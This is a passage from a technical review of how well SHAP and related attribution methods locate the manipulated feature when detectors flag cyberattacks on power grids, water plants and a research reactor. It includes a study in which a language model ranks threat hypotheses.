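A study of a simulated grid shows how a shortcut can appear in a SHAP list. In *Transfer Learning-Based Classification of Cyber Attacks Against Power Grids*, Foster, Takiddin and colleagues used a testbed with ten virtual substations, whose devices communicate over Modbus, another industrial protocol. They recorded 55 features, 10 from the network and 45 from the physical system, and trained neural networks to distinguish normal operation, ransomware and false data injection. In the false-data attack, the intruder flipped a breaker and then replayed valid measurements to hide it.

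For the most accurate network, at 97.2 percent, SHAP gave credit to only nine features. In order, they were the TCP source port, the source and destination IP addresses, the protocol, the destination hardware address, the TCP destination port, the packet length, the source hardware address and one current reading. Six of these features identify the endpoints of a connection, and none of the nine is breaker status.

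Foster and colleagues treat this as a gain in efficiency. When they retrained the network on only the nine features, it reached 97.3 percent accuracy with 83 percent fewer inputs. But a computer usually picks a new source port for each connection, regardless of what the connection carries. If each attack recording contains a few long connections, the network may simply be using the port to identify the recording. Retraining on the same recordings would preserve that shortcut, so the high accuracy doesn't rule it out.

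The breaker status may be missing because the replayed measurements hid the change. But another network in the study, a recurrent one with 94.6 percent accuracy, gave the most credit to the status of breaker 7, and its ten leading features were all physical. The recurrent network was less accurate, but its list was more useful for finding a switched breaker. Foster and colleagues do not compare either list with the breaker that the attacker flipped.

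SHAP is valuable here because it describes the detector, and marginal Shapley values are best suited to this. An engineer can check, for each listed feature, whether an attacker could carry out the same attack without changing it. The address and TCP window size change with the attacker's laptop, but any forged command to open a breaker must include the open instruction.

Features that identify the same machine share credit, so the engineer should add their credits together. If six address and port features each have a credit of 0.08 and packet length has 0.2, packet length ranks first even though the six together have 0.48. The next step is to retrain without the whole group, because if only one feature were removed, the model could use the others in its place. In Foster and colleagues' testbed, the best network still reached 91.9 percent accuracy on physical measurements alone, so dropping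 the addresses and ports might reduce accuracy only slightly.

An address is not always a shortcut, because substations have a short, stable list of devices and an unknown one deserves attention. However, a plain list of permitted addresses can also catch an unknown device, and a careful masquerade uses the address of a real relay.

Testing at another site is the more demanding check. Moore removed hardware addresses from a GOOSE dataset, along with absolute timestamps, which only show when a message occurred in that capture. He then tested five detectors on a second testbed without retraining them, and all did worse. A random forest trained on labelled attacks had performed best on the first testbed, with an F1 score of 0.95, but it held up much less well on the second than recurrent autoencoders trained only on normal traffic. Equipment and attacks can differ between testbeds, so the drop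 does not prove that the forest used shortcuts. SHAP explains the detector's output, so it can show which features contributed to the forest's errors on the second testbed.

### CyTReX and the language model

CyTReX gives the SHAP credits to a language model rather than directly to an analyst, and the model writes a ranked list of threat hypotheses. Popoola and colleagues train one detector to flag unusual DNP3 traffic and a LightGBM classifier to identify the attack, with 99.58 percent accuracy on attack types it was trained on. The language model also receives the outputs of the detector and classifier, rules from a simpler model that imitates the classifier, and entries from public catalogues of attack techniques. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is used and runs on a local computer.

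The experiment adds these ingredients step by step. The table gives the top hypothesis for each of the six trained attacks.

| Actual attack | Detector and classifier | SHAP and rules added | Attack catalogues also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | Cold restart | Cold restart | Denial of service |
| Disable unsolicited reports | Disable unsolicited reports | Cold restart | Replay |
| Initialise data | Rogue master | Cold restart | Replay |
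| Replay | Replay | Replay | Replay |
| Stop application | Device restart | Cold restart | Command injection |
| Warm restart | Warm restart | Cold restart | Denial of service |

Without SHAP, the top hypothesis matched the attack in four of six cases. It matched in two cases with SHAP and the rules, and in one with all the evidence. With SHAP and the rules, the language model output "cold restart" for five different attacks. The evidence in all three versions included the classifier's verdict, which is very accurate on these attacks, so the language model had probably been given the right answer even when its top hypothesis was wrong.

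Popoola and colleagues interpret the full version's answers more generously. A forced restart does deny service, and a command to stop an application is an injected command, so they count such answers as matches in meaning. This raises the full version's score to four out of six, but the version without SHAP reached that score on exact matches alone. They say the full version trades precise labels for richer interpretation. An analyst may well find the extra context useful, but the table doesn't show that SHAP made the diagnosis more accurate.

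Six cases are too few for firm conclusions, and a stronger language model might have used the evidence better. The team also added the SHAP credits and the rules at the same time, so either could have caused the change.

The classifier was not trained on two further attacks, both reconnaissance. One probes which functions a device supports, and the other collects diagnostic information. The full system ranked replay first for both, and none of its three hypotheses for either attack was reconnaissance. A version with only the first detector and the catalogues did slightly better, ranking "data collection" second for the probing attack. The classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on, and SHAP explains that choice. For an unfamiliar attack, SHAP can therefore faithfully explain why the model chose a wrong label. Popoola and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a way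 to recognise attacks outside its known classes.

CyTReX also converts the agreement between SHAP and the rules into a confidence:

verified confidence = model confidence × (0.5 + 0.5 · V)

V is the larger of the agreement score and half of a score for rule quality. If the model's confidence is 0.99 and V is 0.446, the verified confidence is about 0.72. For the detector that recognises the laptop, V would be 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.99.

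Most of the attacks used in training consist of a particular DNP3 function code, such as 18 for stopping an application, so the manipulated field was known. However, the study doesn't rank the features that the explanations credited, so they can't be compared with that field. The system took between two and just over six minutes to produce each set of hypotheses, far longer than a SHAP calculation.

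### IEC 104 with and without the protocol's own fields

For IEC 104, Siganos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection in the Internet of Things*, show how much depends on the inputs. They took one dataset of attacks and described its traffic in two ways, first with general internet flow statistics and then with statistics computed from the IEC 104 messages themselves. A random forest was the best of ten detectors in both cases. It assigned traffic to the right one of 12 classes 66 percent of the time with the general statistics and 85 percent with the protocol statistics. (The two versions used different time limits for a flow, 180 and 120 seconds, which may explain part of the gap.)

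With the general statistics, about a third of the verdicts were wrong. SHAP explains wrong verdicts as readily as correct ones, and its explanations don't necessarily show which verdicts are wrong. For example, an operator may read that certain features point to an unauthorised command when the traffic is actually a flooding attack.

Siganos and colleagues say that explanations help to "identify the root cause of a detected intrusion". They support this with plots of average credit and of a few individual predictions, but don't compare the leading features with the attacks. The comparison would have been fairly easy, because ten of the dataset's 12 attack labels contain the type code of the message involved, such as C_SC_NA_1 for a single on-off command. One could check whether statistics about that message type get the most credit when the model detects that attack.

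Their data preparation could complicate such a check. They removed features that were nearly constant or whose correlation with another feature exceeded 0.9. This step is common and often sensible, but it can remove the feature that the attacker manipulated and leave a correlated feature to get the credit.

### GOOSE counters and missing messages

GOOSE studies deal more directly with the fields that attackers change. In GOOSEIDRS, the masquerade detector of Alberto and colleagues, the manipulated fields are known by design to be the two counters and the breaker command. The detector made 13 errors on 302,238 test messages.

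Changes in the two counters received 84 percent of the importance, the figure that looks most like evidence about how credit is assigned. But it comes from a random forest's built-in importance measure, not from SHAP. The forest had six inputs: the command, the two counters, the change in each counter and the time since the last message. The attack can alter all but the last, so even a random ranking would put a feature the attack can alter first five times out of six.

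Alberto and colleagues use TreeSHAP only for review after the event, on a window from 10 packets before a state change to 20 after it. Their published example plots the detector's attack probability but not the SHAP values, so there is no ranking to compare with the forged fields. Live alarms instead come with simple indicators, such as sqNum going backwards or the state changing without a command. The system also automatically sends a corrective GOOSE message when the score crosses the attack threshold. In 94 live trials, the median time from detection to the response record was 7.8 milliseconds.

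The training data make the task easier than it would be on a working grid. The team expanded one publisher's recorded stream into just over a million messages and aimed to put about 40 percent of its states under attack. They then split the messages at random, so messages from the same forged burst could end up in both the training and the test data. Features that average over the previous 100 packets would make those messages look alike. The team also tested the detector live on relays from several manufacturers, and random splitting could not have inflated those results.

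The closest match between SHAP credit and a known GOOSE attack is in *Otimização do Ataque Grayhole ao Protocolo GOOSE*, by Mundt, Zomer and colleagues. In a grayhole attack, a compromised device silently drops some of the messages it should send. The researchers simulated this with drop rates from 3 to 90 percent, plus one dataset in which the rate kept changing, and trained random forest, XGBoost and naive Bayes detectors. For the random forest and XGBoost, SHAP gave the most credit to the time since the previous message and the change in sqNum, whatever the drop rate. For naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method, almost all the credit went to the time since the previous message.

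The attack directly changes both features. If messages 7 and 9 arrive but message 8 does not, sqNum rises by two and the time gap is longer than usual. Mundt and colleagues make this argument, so they compare the credits with the known manipulation, but only by reasoning about average plots and without a score for individual alarms.

Even here, the explanation only partly identifies the cause. The dropped message never reaches the detector, so the researchers attached the attack label to the next message that arrived, which is genuine. An operator who inspects that message will find nothing wrong with it. The two features indicate that a message is missing, but they would also do so if a congested switch had lost the packet, and Mundt and colleagues warn that congestion can cause false alarms. Their simulation starts after the attacker has taken over the device, so the data do not include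 the root cause.

### Reconstruction errors at a Spanish substation

Lozano-Paredes and colleagues trained two autoencoders on traffic from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. They rank features by the autoencoders' squared reconstruction errors instead of Shapley values. This method needs no background data or artificial records and takes almost no extra computation.

The features were also designed so that engineers can connect them to the protocol's rules. Six describe sequence, such as the range of sqNum values within a short window and the largest jump in stNum, and the others describe timing and volume. An error in the range of sqNum is easier to act on than one in the initial TCP window. Much of the explanation's clarity comes from this choice of features, and Shapley values computed on them would be just as readable.

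The test data came from a different source, a public laboratory dataset with 18 devices and three kinds of attack. For suppressed messages and manipulated data, the range of sqNum and the largest stNum jump contributed most to the error. For floods, the packet count and the average permitted lifetime became important, especially in windows of one second or more. Lozano-Paredes and colleagues knew the attack types and argue that the leading features fit them. As in the grayhole study, they compare by attack type and give no count of how often the top feature was a manipulated one.

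The explanations match suppression and flooding attacks convincingly. Data manipulation is harder to explain because the attacker forges a value such as a breaker position, which no feature contains. Message content affects the features only through average packet length. The counters rank highest partly because the forged field was not among the features, so the operator learns that the sequence of messages broke but not which command or reading was false.

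The study also reports contributions only for the attacks, although the laboratory dataset includes busbar faults and breaker failures. It therefore does not show whether a real fault would produce a different list of contributions from a forged one, which is what an operator would most like to know.

False alarms are also a practical problem. With half-second windows, the sequence model caught 62 of the 66 attack windows and raised 11 false alarms. The timing model caught 59 and raised 2,031 false alarms, which is under 1 percent of normal windows and a rate Lozano-Paredes and colleagues consider acceptable. But either model can raise the alarm, so there would be about 30 false alarms for every attack window, and most of the explanations an operator saw would concern ordinary variation in timing.

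Zografopoulos and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's squared error by its average on normal data, which would help with features that are always noisy. Suppose a timing feature has a squared error of 0.5 and averages 0.4 on normal data, while a counter feature has 0.3 and averages 0.01. Timing has the larger raw error, but the ratios are 1.25 for timing and 30 for the counter, so dividing ranks the counter first, and the counter is the one behaving unusually.

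## Planted attacks: how often the credited feature is the manipulated one

When researchers plant an attack, they know which reading or command they changed, so they can check how high an explanation ranks it. Repeating this for every attack in a dataset gives a success rate, which neither a fidelity audit nor a plausible plot can provide. However, this rate measures only how well explanations identify the manipulated feature, not the root cause.

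The broadest early test of this kind is the 2024 study by Fung and colleagues. Their detectors use process values, such as tank levels, flows and pump states, instead of network packets. None of the three plants in the study is a power grid.

### 156 known manipulations

Two of the plants are real water systems in Singapore, the treatment plant SWaT and a distribution system called WADI. Their staff carried out 47 attacks, some on several devices at once. Fung and colleagues count each altered device separately, which gives 67 manipulations. The third plant is a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In each 40-hour run, Fung and colleagues altered one sensor or actuator by two, three or five standard deviations and let the simulation continue to the end. Of 100 runs, 11 ended in a shutdown that prevented data collection. The other 89 bring the total to 156 manipulations.

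The study used five detectors. Two are statistical methods, an autoregressive model and one called PASAD, which examine each feature on its own. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the next value of every feature from the previous 50 time steps. Like an autoencoder, they raise an alarm when the average squared difference between predicted and observed values is unusually large.

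The simplest way to find the manipulated feature is to rank the features by their own gaps, which the study calls raw error. Against this baseline Fung and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on the neural networks. They include SHAP, LIME, a security-oriented relative of LIME called LEMNA, and the saliency map, which uses the detector's slopes. The score is AvgRank:

AvgRank = (1/M) · Σ_m r_m / n_m

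M is the number of manipulations, r_m is the manipulated feature's position in the list for manipulation m, and n_m is the number of features in that plant. A perfect method scores close to 0, and a random order scores slightly above 0.5.

### About ten places down the list

Earlier studies had made raw error look good. One located eight of ten SWaT attacks with its few highest-error features, and another located both of the two attacks it tried. Over the full set of detected attacks, the results were much weaker:

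| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated feature first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

SHAP did worse than raw error on all three neural networks. At the time of the alarm, its AvgRank was 0.224 for the CNN, 0.193 for the GRU and 0.214 for the LSTM.

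SWaT has 51 features. In a plant of that size, SHAP's scores correspond to an average position of about 10th or 11th, and the neural networks' raw errors to between 7th and 10th. An operator who worked down the SHAP list would on average check nine or ten untouched devices before reaching the manipulated one. That is still much better than a random list, where the average position would be 26th. (The same team asked a few operators how useful such imperfect lists would be.)

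An average position can hide very uneven results. If the manipulated feature ranked first in nine alarms and last in a tenth, its average position would be 6th, although it never ranked 6th in any alarm. The table shows signs of this. The CNN's raw errors put the manipulated feature first more often than the GRU's did, yet the CNN has the worse AvgRank, so its misses must have been further off on average. The networks also detected different attacks, so comparisons between rows are rough.

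The failures do not seem to come from SHAP's arithmetic. In a preliminary test, Fung and colleagues took a stretch of normal data, set the error to zero by treating the network's prediction as the true outcome, and then altered a single input by two standard deviations. For the CNN on SWaT, SHAP ranked the altered feature about six times closer to the top than raw error did, but it had no such advantage on the chemical plant. Explanations that pass a clean test like this can still fail when the plant reacts to the attack.

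### SHAP explained one prediction, not the alarm

The main qualification to these results is that SHAP explained only the value the network predicted for the feature with the highest error, rather than dividing the alarm score among the features.

SHAP can help or hurt, depending on what the attacker changed. Suppose a detector on a power line receives the breaker's status and the line current. An attacker forges the status as "open" while the line carries 400 amperes. The network has learned that an open breaker means no current, so it predicts about 0. The current now has the largest error, so ranking by raw error puts it first. SHAP credits the forged status because that input pushed the prediction down to about 0.

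Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the breaker status unchanged and forges the current as 900 amperes. At first the network still predicts about 400, because its input consists of earlier, genuine values. Raw error again ranks the current first, this time correctly. SHAP divides the reasonable prediction of 400 among the inputs, and may give most of the credit to the breaker status or to the current on a neighbouring line.

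The measured results partly fit this account. On actuators with a continuous setting, such as a valve that can be 40 percent open, raw error did badly (0.306 to 0.385) and SHAP did very well (0.039 to 0.059). On sensors the two were nearly equal (0.152 to 0.162 for raw error, 0.149 to 0.181 for SHAP). These scores come from calculations timed to the start of the attack, when the manipulated sensor's false values were already in the input and SHAP could credit them.

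The study therefore does not show how well SHAP would do if it divided the whole alarm score, as Takeishi and Kawahara's method does. In the same experiment, the saliency map explained the total error and scored 0.221 to 0.257 at alarm time, slightly worse than SHAP. This suggests that changing what SHAP explains would not be enough by itself, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Alarms that come too early or too late

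The networks read 50 time steps, so the delay between the attack and the alarm determines how many of those steps contain manipulated values. If the alarm sounds five seconds after the attack starts, about 45 of the 50 values for the manipulated sensor are still genuine, and the explanation mostly describes normal operation.

If the alarm sounds much later, the input contains many manipulated values, but the plant has also reacted to them. In one SWaT attack, the attackers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which made the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The GRU's prediction error for that sensor was too small to set off an alarm. The GRU detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, because by then many other features had also drifted from their predicted values.

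The next table groups the alarms of all three networks by delay. Each range runs from the best network to the worst.

| Delay before the alarm | Alarms | SHAP AvgRank | Raw-error AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 time steps | 146 | 0.207–0.279 | 0.200–0.253 |
| 50–99 time steps | 31 | 0.071–0.113 | 0.101–0.228 |
| 100 or more | 125 | 0.182–0.220 | 0.087–0.149 |

In the middle group, which held only about one alarm in ten, SHAP ranked the manipulated feature between 4th and 6th out of 51 features. The comparison is not quite fair, because attacks that a network detects late differ from those it detects at once, and an alarm in the first seconds of an attack may be a coincidence.

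Fung and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, recomputing the explanations with an input window that began exactly when the attack did, which they call the "best-guess" timing. SHAP improved for every network, to between 0.139 and 0.171. They conclude that attribution methods beat raw error when the window starts with the anomaly, but the difference is negligible for SHAP, which was slightly ahead of raw error for two networks and slightly behind for the third. LEMNA, with scores of 0.083 to 0.112, accounts for most of the claimed advantage.

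Engineers at a working plant don't know when an attack began, so they can't use the best-guess timing when the alarm sounds. Investigators could approximate it later by trying several starting points in the stored data. SHAP also did almost as well on attacks the networks had missed (0.172 to 0.195), whereas the scores for raw error worsened to between 0.334 and 0.379. An engineer who suspects that something happened on a certain afternoon could therefore run SHAP on the records even if no alarm sounded.

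The delay between an attack and its effects would be different on a grid. A closed valve takes minutes to empty a tank, and until then only the valve's position is abnormal. Opening a breaker changes the currents on neighbouring lines almost immediately. If field units report every ten seconds, as in the grids that Wagner and colleagues simulated, the first record after the attack may already contain both the breaker's new position and the changed currents. There might then be no interval, as there was in the water plants, when SHAP can credit the manipulated feature before others become abnormal. A forged voltage reading, however, changes nothing else until a controller or a person acts on it. Explanations might make such forgeries easier to identify on a grid than in these plants, provided that the detector notices them.

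### Small, gradual and simultaneous changes

The manipulations ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations from the feature's usual value, and the smaller ones were harder to find. For SHAP, the correlation between the logarithm of the manipulation's size and the manipulated feature's AvgRank was between −0.50 and −0.60. A change of 0.06 standard deviations is well within ordinary variation, so it provides little signal for either the detector or the explanation. This limits what explanations add, because the manipulations they find more easily are the larger ones, and a change of 30 standard deviations would probably stand out on an ordinary display.

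An attacker can also hide by changing a value slowly. Fung and colleagues tested this in the chemical-plant simulator, where they brought sensors to the same false value in three ways. They compared the five cases that all three networks detected in every version:

| Manipulation | Delay before the alarm | SHAP AvgRank | Raw-error AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed false value | 174–242 s | 0.174–0.223 | 0.064–0.087 |
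| Fixed amount added to the real value | 571–1,132 s | 0.377–0.472 | 0.102–0.151 |
| Slow ramp | 1,090–1,316 s | 0.362–0.464 | 0.072–0.147 |

With the two stealthier versions, SHAP did about as well as a random ordering of the features, while raw error remained useful. Adding an amount to the sensor's readings preserves their natural noise, and the ramp is slow enough for the network's predictions to adjust to the false trend. Five cases is a small sample, but the ramp closely resembles one of Wagner and colleagues' grid scenarios, in which an attacker raises a reported voltage over ten minutes.

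Attacks on several devices also seemed harder to explain. SHAP scored 0.141 to 0.159 when the attacker changed one feature and 0.225 to 0.243 when the attacker changed several. After correction for multiple tests, only the GRU's difference was statistically significant. LEMNA's score rose much more, from about 0.07 to 0.25, which removed its lead over SHAP. But every run in the chemical plant changed a single feature, so the comparison is partly between a clean simulation and two real plants.

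### Pumps, valves and breakers

On-off actuators were the worst case for SHAP, with AvgRanks of 0.275, 0.325 and 0.333 for the three networks. In a list of 51 features, that is between 14th and 17th place, whereas continuous actuators would be 2nd or 3rd. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods fail because they treat a category as a quantity. The methods treat a valve halfway between "off" and "on" as a possible input, although the network has never seen one.

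A breaker is also an on-off device, so the result suggests that SHAP may not point to a forged trip command. But the two groups of actuators differ in more than their encoding. The on-off pumps and valves belong to the water plants, while most of the continuous actuators probably belong to the simulated chemical plant, where the researchers changed one thing at a time, by at least two standard deviations.

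How often a device switches may matter as much as its having only two positions. Consider a pump that runs half the time. Its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so forcing it on or off is a change of just one standard deviation. A breaker that is open in one record out of 1,000 has an average of 0.999 and a standard deviation of about 0.032. Opening it is a change of

0.999 / 0.032 ≈ 31 standard deviations

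By this measure, an unexpected breaker operation is a very large manipulation, and larger ones were easier to find. A few SWaT attacks are consistent with this. Franco de la Peña and colleagues explained a classifier on that plant with SHAP and their own method, ShaTS, and list the leading devices for each attack. When the attackers switched on P102, a backup pump, both methods ranked it first, SHAP with 11.6 percent of the credit and ShaTS with 82.1 percent. When the attackers manipulated MV101, an inlet valve that regularly opens and closes, neither method ranked it first.

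Rarity helps only up to a point, because if a breaker never opens in the training data, its column is constant and the network cannot learn how an open breaker affects the current. Data preparation may even have removed the column. A utility that wants explanations to identify breakers would have to include genuine switching operations in its training data and still test the result on breakers.

### Retests on the water plants

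Later work on the same two water plants shows that how often SHAP finds the manipulated feature depends heavily on the plant and its attacks. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, trained an LSTM detector with the same settings and averaged the explanations over the 50 time steps after each detection. On SWaT, SHAP ranked the manipulated feature first only 6.3 percent of the time, with an AvgRank of 0.291, or about 15th of 51 features. On WADI's single-feature attacks, it did so 70.7 percent of the time, with an AvgRank of 0.154.

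The WADI figure comes from a small sample, since that dataset has only nine single-feature attacks. Extending the list from one feature to ten raised SHAP's hit rate only from 70.7 to 75 percent, so SHAP usually either ranked the manipulated feature first or left it out of the top ten. An operator would therefore gain little by reading past the first feature.

Avdalović and colleagues argue that SHAP does poorly because it credits features one at a time, and that explanations should model pairs. Their method fits a factorisation machine, a simple model with one weight per feature and one per pair, to the detector's responses around the alarm. On SWaT attacks that manipulated several features, it ranked a manipulated feature first in 25 percent of cases, against 10 percent for SHAP, and had a better AvgRank, 0.154 against 0.189. Modelling pairs may therefore help with such attacks, although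 the detector had caught only eight of them. Over all the SWaT attacks, SHAP had the better AvgRank, 0.291 against 0.338 for the best version of the new method.

In this retest, SHAP did better on multi-feature attacks than on SWaT attacks as a whole, the reverse of what Fung and colleagues found. Their single-feature group included all the chemical-plant runs, whereas this retest has none, which supports the suspicion that their gap came as much from the plants as from the number of features. The scoring could also contribute, because an attack with two correct answers gives an explanation two chances to rank one near the top. Avdalović and colleagues define their measures only for a single attacked feature.

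SHAP did better, though still not well, at explaining a classifier's verdict, which avoids the problem of choosing one prediction to explain. In the ShaTS comparison by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, it ranked an attacked device first in 6 of 21 attacks, or 29 percent. Two of its mistakes gave the most credit to the same first-stage flow meter, FIT101. In one, the attacked device was the inlet valve MV101, which is at least in the same stage of the plant. In the other, it was a valve in the fifth stage, yet FIT101 still ranked first with 20 percent of the credit. When a feature ranks first whatever the attacker does, its rank reflects the detector's general behavior rather than the particular attack.

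SWaT has also remained difficult for newer methods. For ten of the 24 attacks listed in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the top three included no manipulated device. Papers can also differ on the correct answer for an attack. For SWaT's first attack, SHAP blamed FIT101. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) counts this as an error and gives the tank's level sensor, LIT101, as the correct answer, whereas Franco de la Peña and colleagues give the valve MV101. SHAP is wrong in both cases, but the digital-twin method, which ranked LIT101 first, is right only if LIT101 is the correct answer.

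### A reactor whose normal behaviour is known

The most favourable result comes from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) simulated an intruder who hides an emergency shutdown. The intruder records 20 seconds of steady operation and plays it back five times, so the operators see full power while the reactor shuts down. The researchers replayed one to six of nine signals, then used an autoencoder to detect the attack and a version of SHAP for time windows to find the replayed signals.

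The method identified the right number of signals in all six cases and correctly marked 95 to 99 percent of each replayed stretch. The errors came at the start and end of each stretch, because the method took about ten seconds to recognise the attack and kept marking the signals for about ten seconds after it ended.

This test differed from those on water plants in two ways. SHAP explained the reconstruction error of the whole window instead of one feature's prediction, and the background data were each signal's normal second-by-second behavior during an emergency shutdown instead of a general average. SHAP therefore credited each signal according to how much the error changed when that signal was replaced with its expected course.

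The second choice probably explains much of the result. With the expected course of every signal available, subtracting it from the observed course would also expose a replayed signal, without Shapley values. Vasili and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their six cases also all use one kind of event and add signals in a fixed order. A utility could prepare a similar baseline for a planned switching operation, because engineers know which breaker will open and roughly how the currents will shift. It could not prepare one for a short circuit at an unknown location.

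*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study on the same reactor, shows that the manipulated signals need not receive the highest credit. It reversed the deception, with forged data showing a shutdown while the reactor stayed at power. A network predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead, and SHAP divided the prediction error among the input signals. Some forged signals received negative credit, while genuine signals received credit near zero.

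The false control-rod positions received negative values because the attacker had taken them from the same real shutdown as the false neutron count. They therefore helped the network predict the false count, which made the error smaller. An operator looking for the largest positive credit would have missed them. Dahm and colleagues know how to read the negative values because they planted the attack, and they report averages over many shutdowns, not how often this reading identifies the right signals.

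They also wrote simple consistency rules, such as requiring the reported rate of change to match the change in the count. When they forged only the count, the data broke this rule at every point they had flagged as anomalous. When they also forged the rate to match, the rule detected nothing, but another rule that compares the rate with the rod movements caught about a quarter of the points. A grid has similar relations. For example, a line with an open breaker should carry no current. A violated rule immediately narrows the search to two or three values.

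### Locating false data on the grid

Research on locating attacks in power grids has mostly trained models to identify the compromised places directly, rather than explaining a detector's alarms afterward. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, do this on two standard model grids with 118 and 300 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. Their network takes the grid's wiring plan and measurements as input. It reaches an F1 score of up to 93.9 percent for detecting false data and up to 85.0 percent for locating it. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach on grids with 14 and 300 buses.

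An F1 score of 85 percent is not comparable with SHAP's results on water plants, because F1 counts both missed locations and locations wrongly flagged, while AvgRank measures a position in a list. More importantly, a trained locator learns from examples labelled with the correct location. Designers can simulate as many of these as they want, but only for attacks they have thought of. SHAP needs no labelled examples when the detector has learned only normal behaviour.

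The same simulations would allow a direct test of Shapley credit on the grid. The researchers know which measurements they falsified in each case, so they could train an ordinary detector on the same data, compute the credits and count how often a falsified measurement ranks first. No such test on the scale of Fung and colleagues' study appears to exist yet, either for measurements or for GOOSE, DNP3 and IEC 104 messages.

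Recent grid studies apply Shapley values to false data, but for other purposes. *Vulnerability of data driven transient stability prediction* (2026) uses SHAP to show how injected data push a model towards classifying an unstable grid as stable. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, point out that a measurement that strongly influences a model may be a poor target for an attacker, because changing it is easy to detect. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the most influential measurement is the one an attacker changed.

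### What one good plot can show

Many papers rely on a single plot instead of counting how often the credited feature is the manipulated one. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework for Proactive Detection and Risk Explanation* (2023) presents a figure of Shapley coefficients for attacks on solar and battery equipment and concludes that it "assures" fairness and transparency. Popoola and colleagues similarly relied on ExCYDER's summary plot.

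A plot that ranks the manipulated feature first is weak evidence if the researchers could choose which attack to show. At the SWaT success rate of 6.3 percent, 34 detected attacks would still yield about two such plots. A short series of attacks is not much stronger evidence, because a method that succeeds half the time will get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

Avdalović and colleagues give both an example and overall results for the same method. In the example, a SWaT attack manipulates two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, and those two receive the highest individual weights, with a flow meter close behind. Across all the multi-feature attacks on that plant, they report that a manipulated feature ranked first in only 25 percent of cases and in the top five in 35 percent.

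## Experiments with methods that use causal or contextual structure

The SHAP explanations that did poorly on the water plants were computed from a detector, an alarm and some background records, without information about which devices affect which others or what is normal for the plant's current state. Researchers have tried adding both kinds of information. Some methods use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Others compare the alarm with past normal periods that resemble the present one. Their tests used data from simulations, a river, cloud services, a blast furnace and water plants, but no GOOSE, DNP3 or IEC 104 traffic.

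### Dividing blame among mechanisms

*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley formula to divide how unusual a real measurement is among the mechanisms that produced it. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues instead divide a model's output among its input features.

The method needs a causal graph without loops and an equation for each variable:

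X_j = f_j(parents of X_j, N_j)

The noise term N_j stands for everything that affects X_j apart from its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Measure how rare the flagged value x is, as S(x) = −ln P(a value at least as extreme as x).
2. Work out each noise term at the time of the alarm. In the simplest models this is the observed value minus the value that the parents predict.
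3. Keep some noise terms at their alarm values, draw the rest at random from their normal range, and compute how often the flagged variable would still be as extreme.
4. Average each noise term's effect on the logarithm of that probability over all orders, as in any Shapley calculation.

The credits add up to S(x). *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of the paper, shows by example why this differs from picking the most unusual reading. In grid terms, suppose a feeder has two current sensors, and the downstream reading equals the upstream one plus independent noise. Both the upstream reading and the noise normally vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. During an alarm the upstream reading is 2 and the noise is 1, so the downstream reading is 3. That is 2.12 of its own standard deviations from normal, slightly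 more than the upstream sensor's 2, although most of the deviation came from upstream.

Applying the four steps to these numbers gives:

| Noise terms kept at their alarm values | Chance of a downstream reading this extreme |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.4% |
| Upstream only | 15.9% |
| Downstream only | 2.3% |
| Both | 100% |

The upstream credit is ½ · [ln(0.159/0.034) + ln(1/0.023)] ≈ 2.66. The downstream credit is ½ · [ln(0.023/0.034) + ln(1/0.159)] ≈ 0.72. The upstream mechanism therefore gets 79 percent of the credit, even though ranking by raw deviation would put the downstream sensor first. This shows that the Shapley rule can be used to identify a cause. Most alarm explanations fail to do so because of their players and value function, not the averaging.

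When several conditions were all necessary for an event, the rarer ones get more credit. For example, if a breaker opens only when it is in remote mode (true 99 percent of the time) and receives a trip command (one record in 1,000), remote mode gets a credit of 0.01 and the command gets 6.9. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that only rare events can explain a rare event. Giving rare conditions more credit suits equipment faults better than intrusions, because an attacker can use routine commands at routine times, and each command would get little credit.

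In this work, "root cause" also has a narrower meaning than it does for an operator, namely a variable whose mechanism behaved unexpectedly. A large noise term at the downstream sensor could come from a broken sensor, a forged reading or a real fault between the two sensors. The method indicates where the trouble entered the measured system, but not what it was.

### Simulations and a river

To test the method, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations and disturbed one to five noise terms in each of 10,000 test cases. With the correct graph, their ranking was better than one based on each variable's own deviation. Deleting 10, 20 and 40 percent of the arrows made their ranking progressively worse, but never worse than the simpler one. They warn against generalising from this result, since an equation can be wrong in many other ways.

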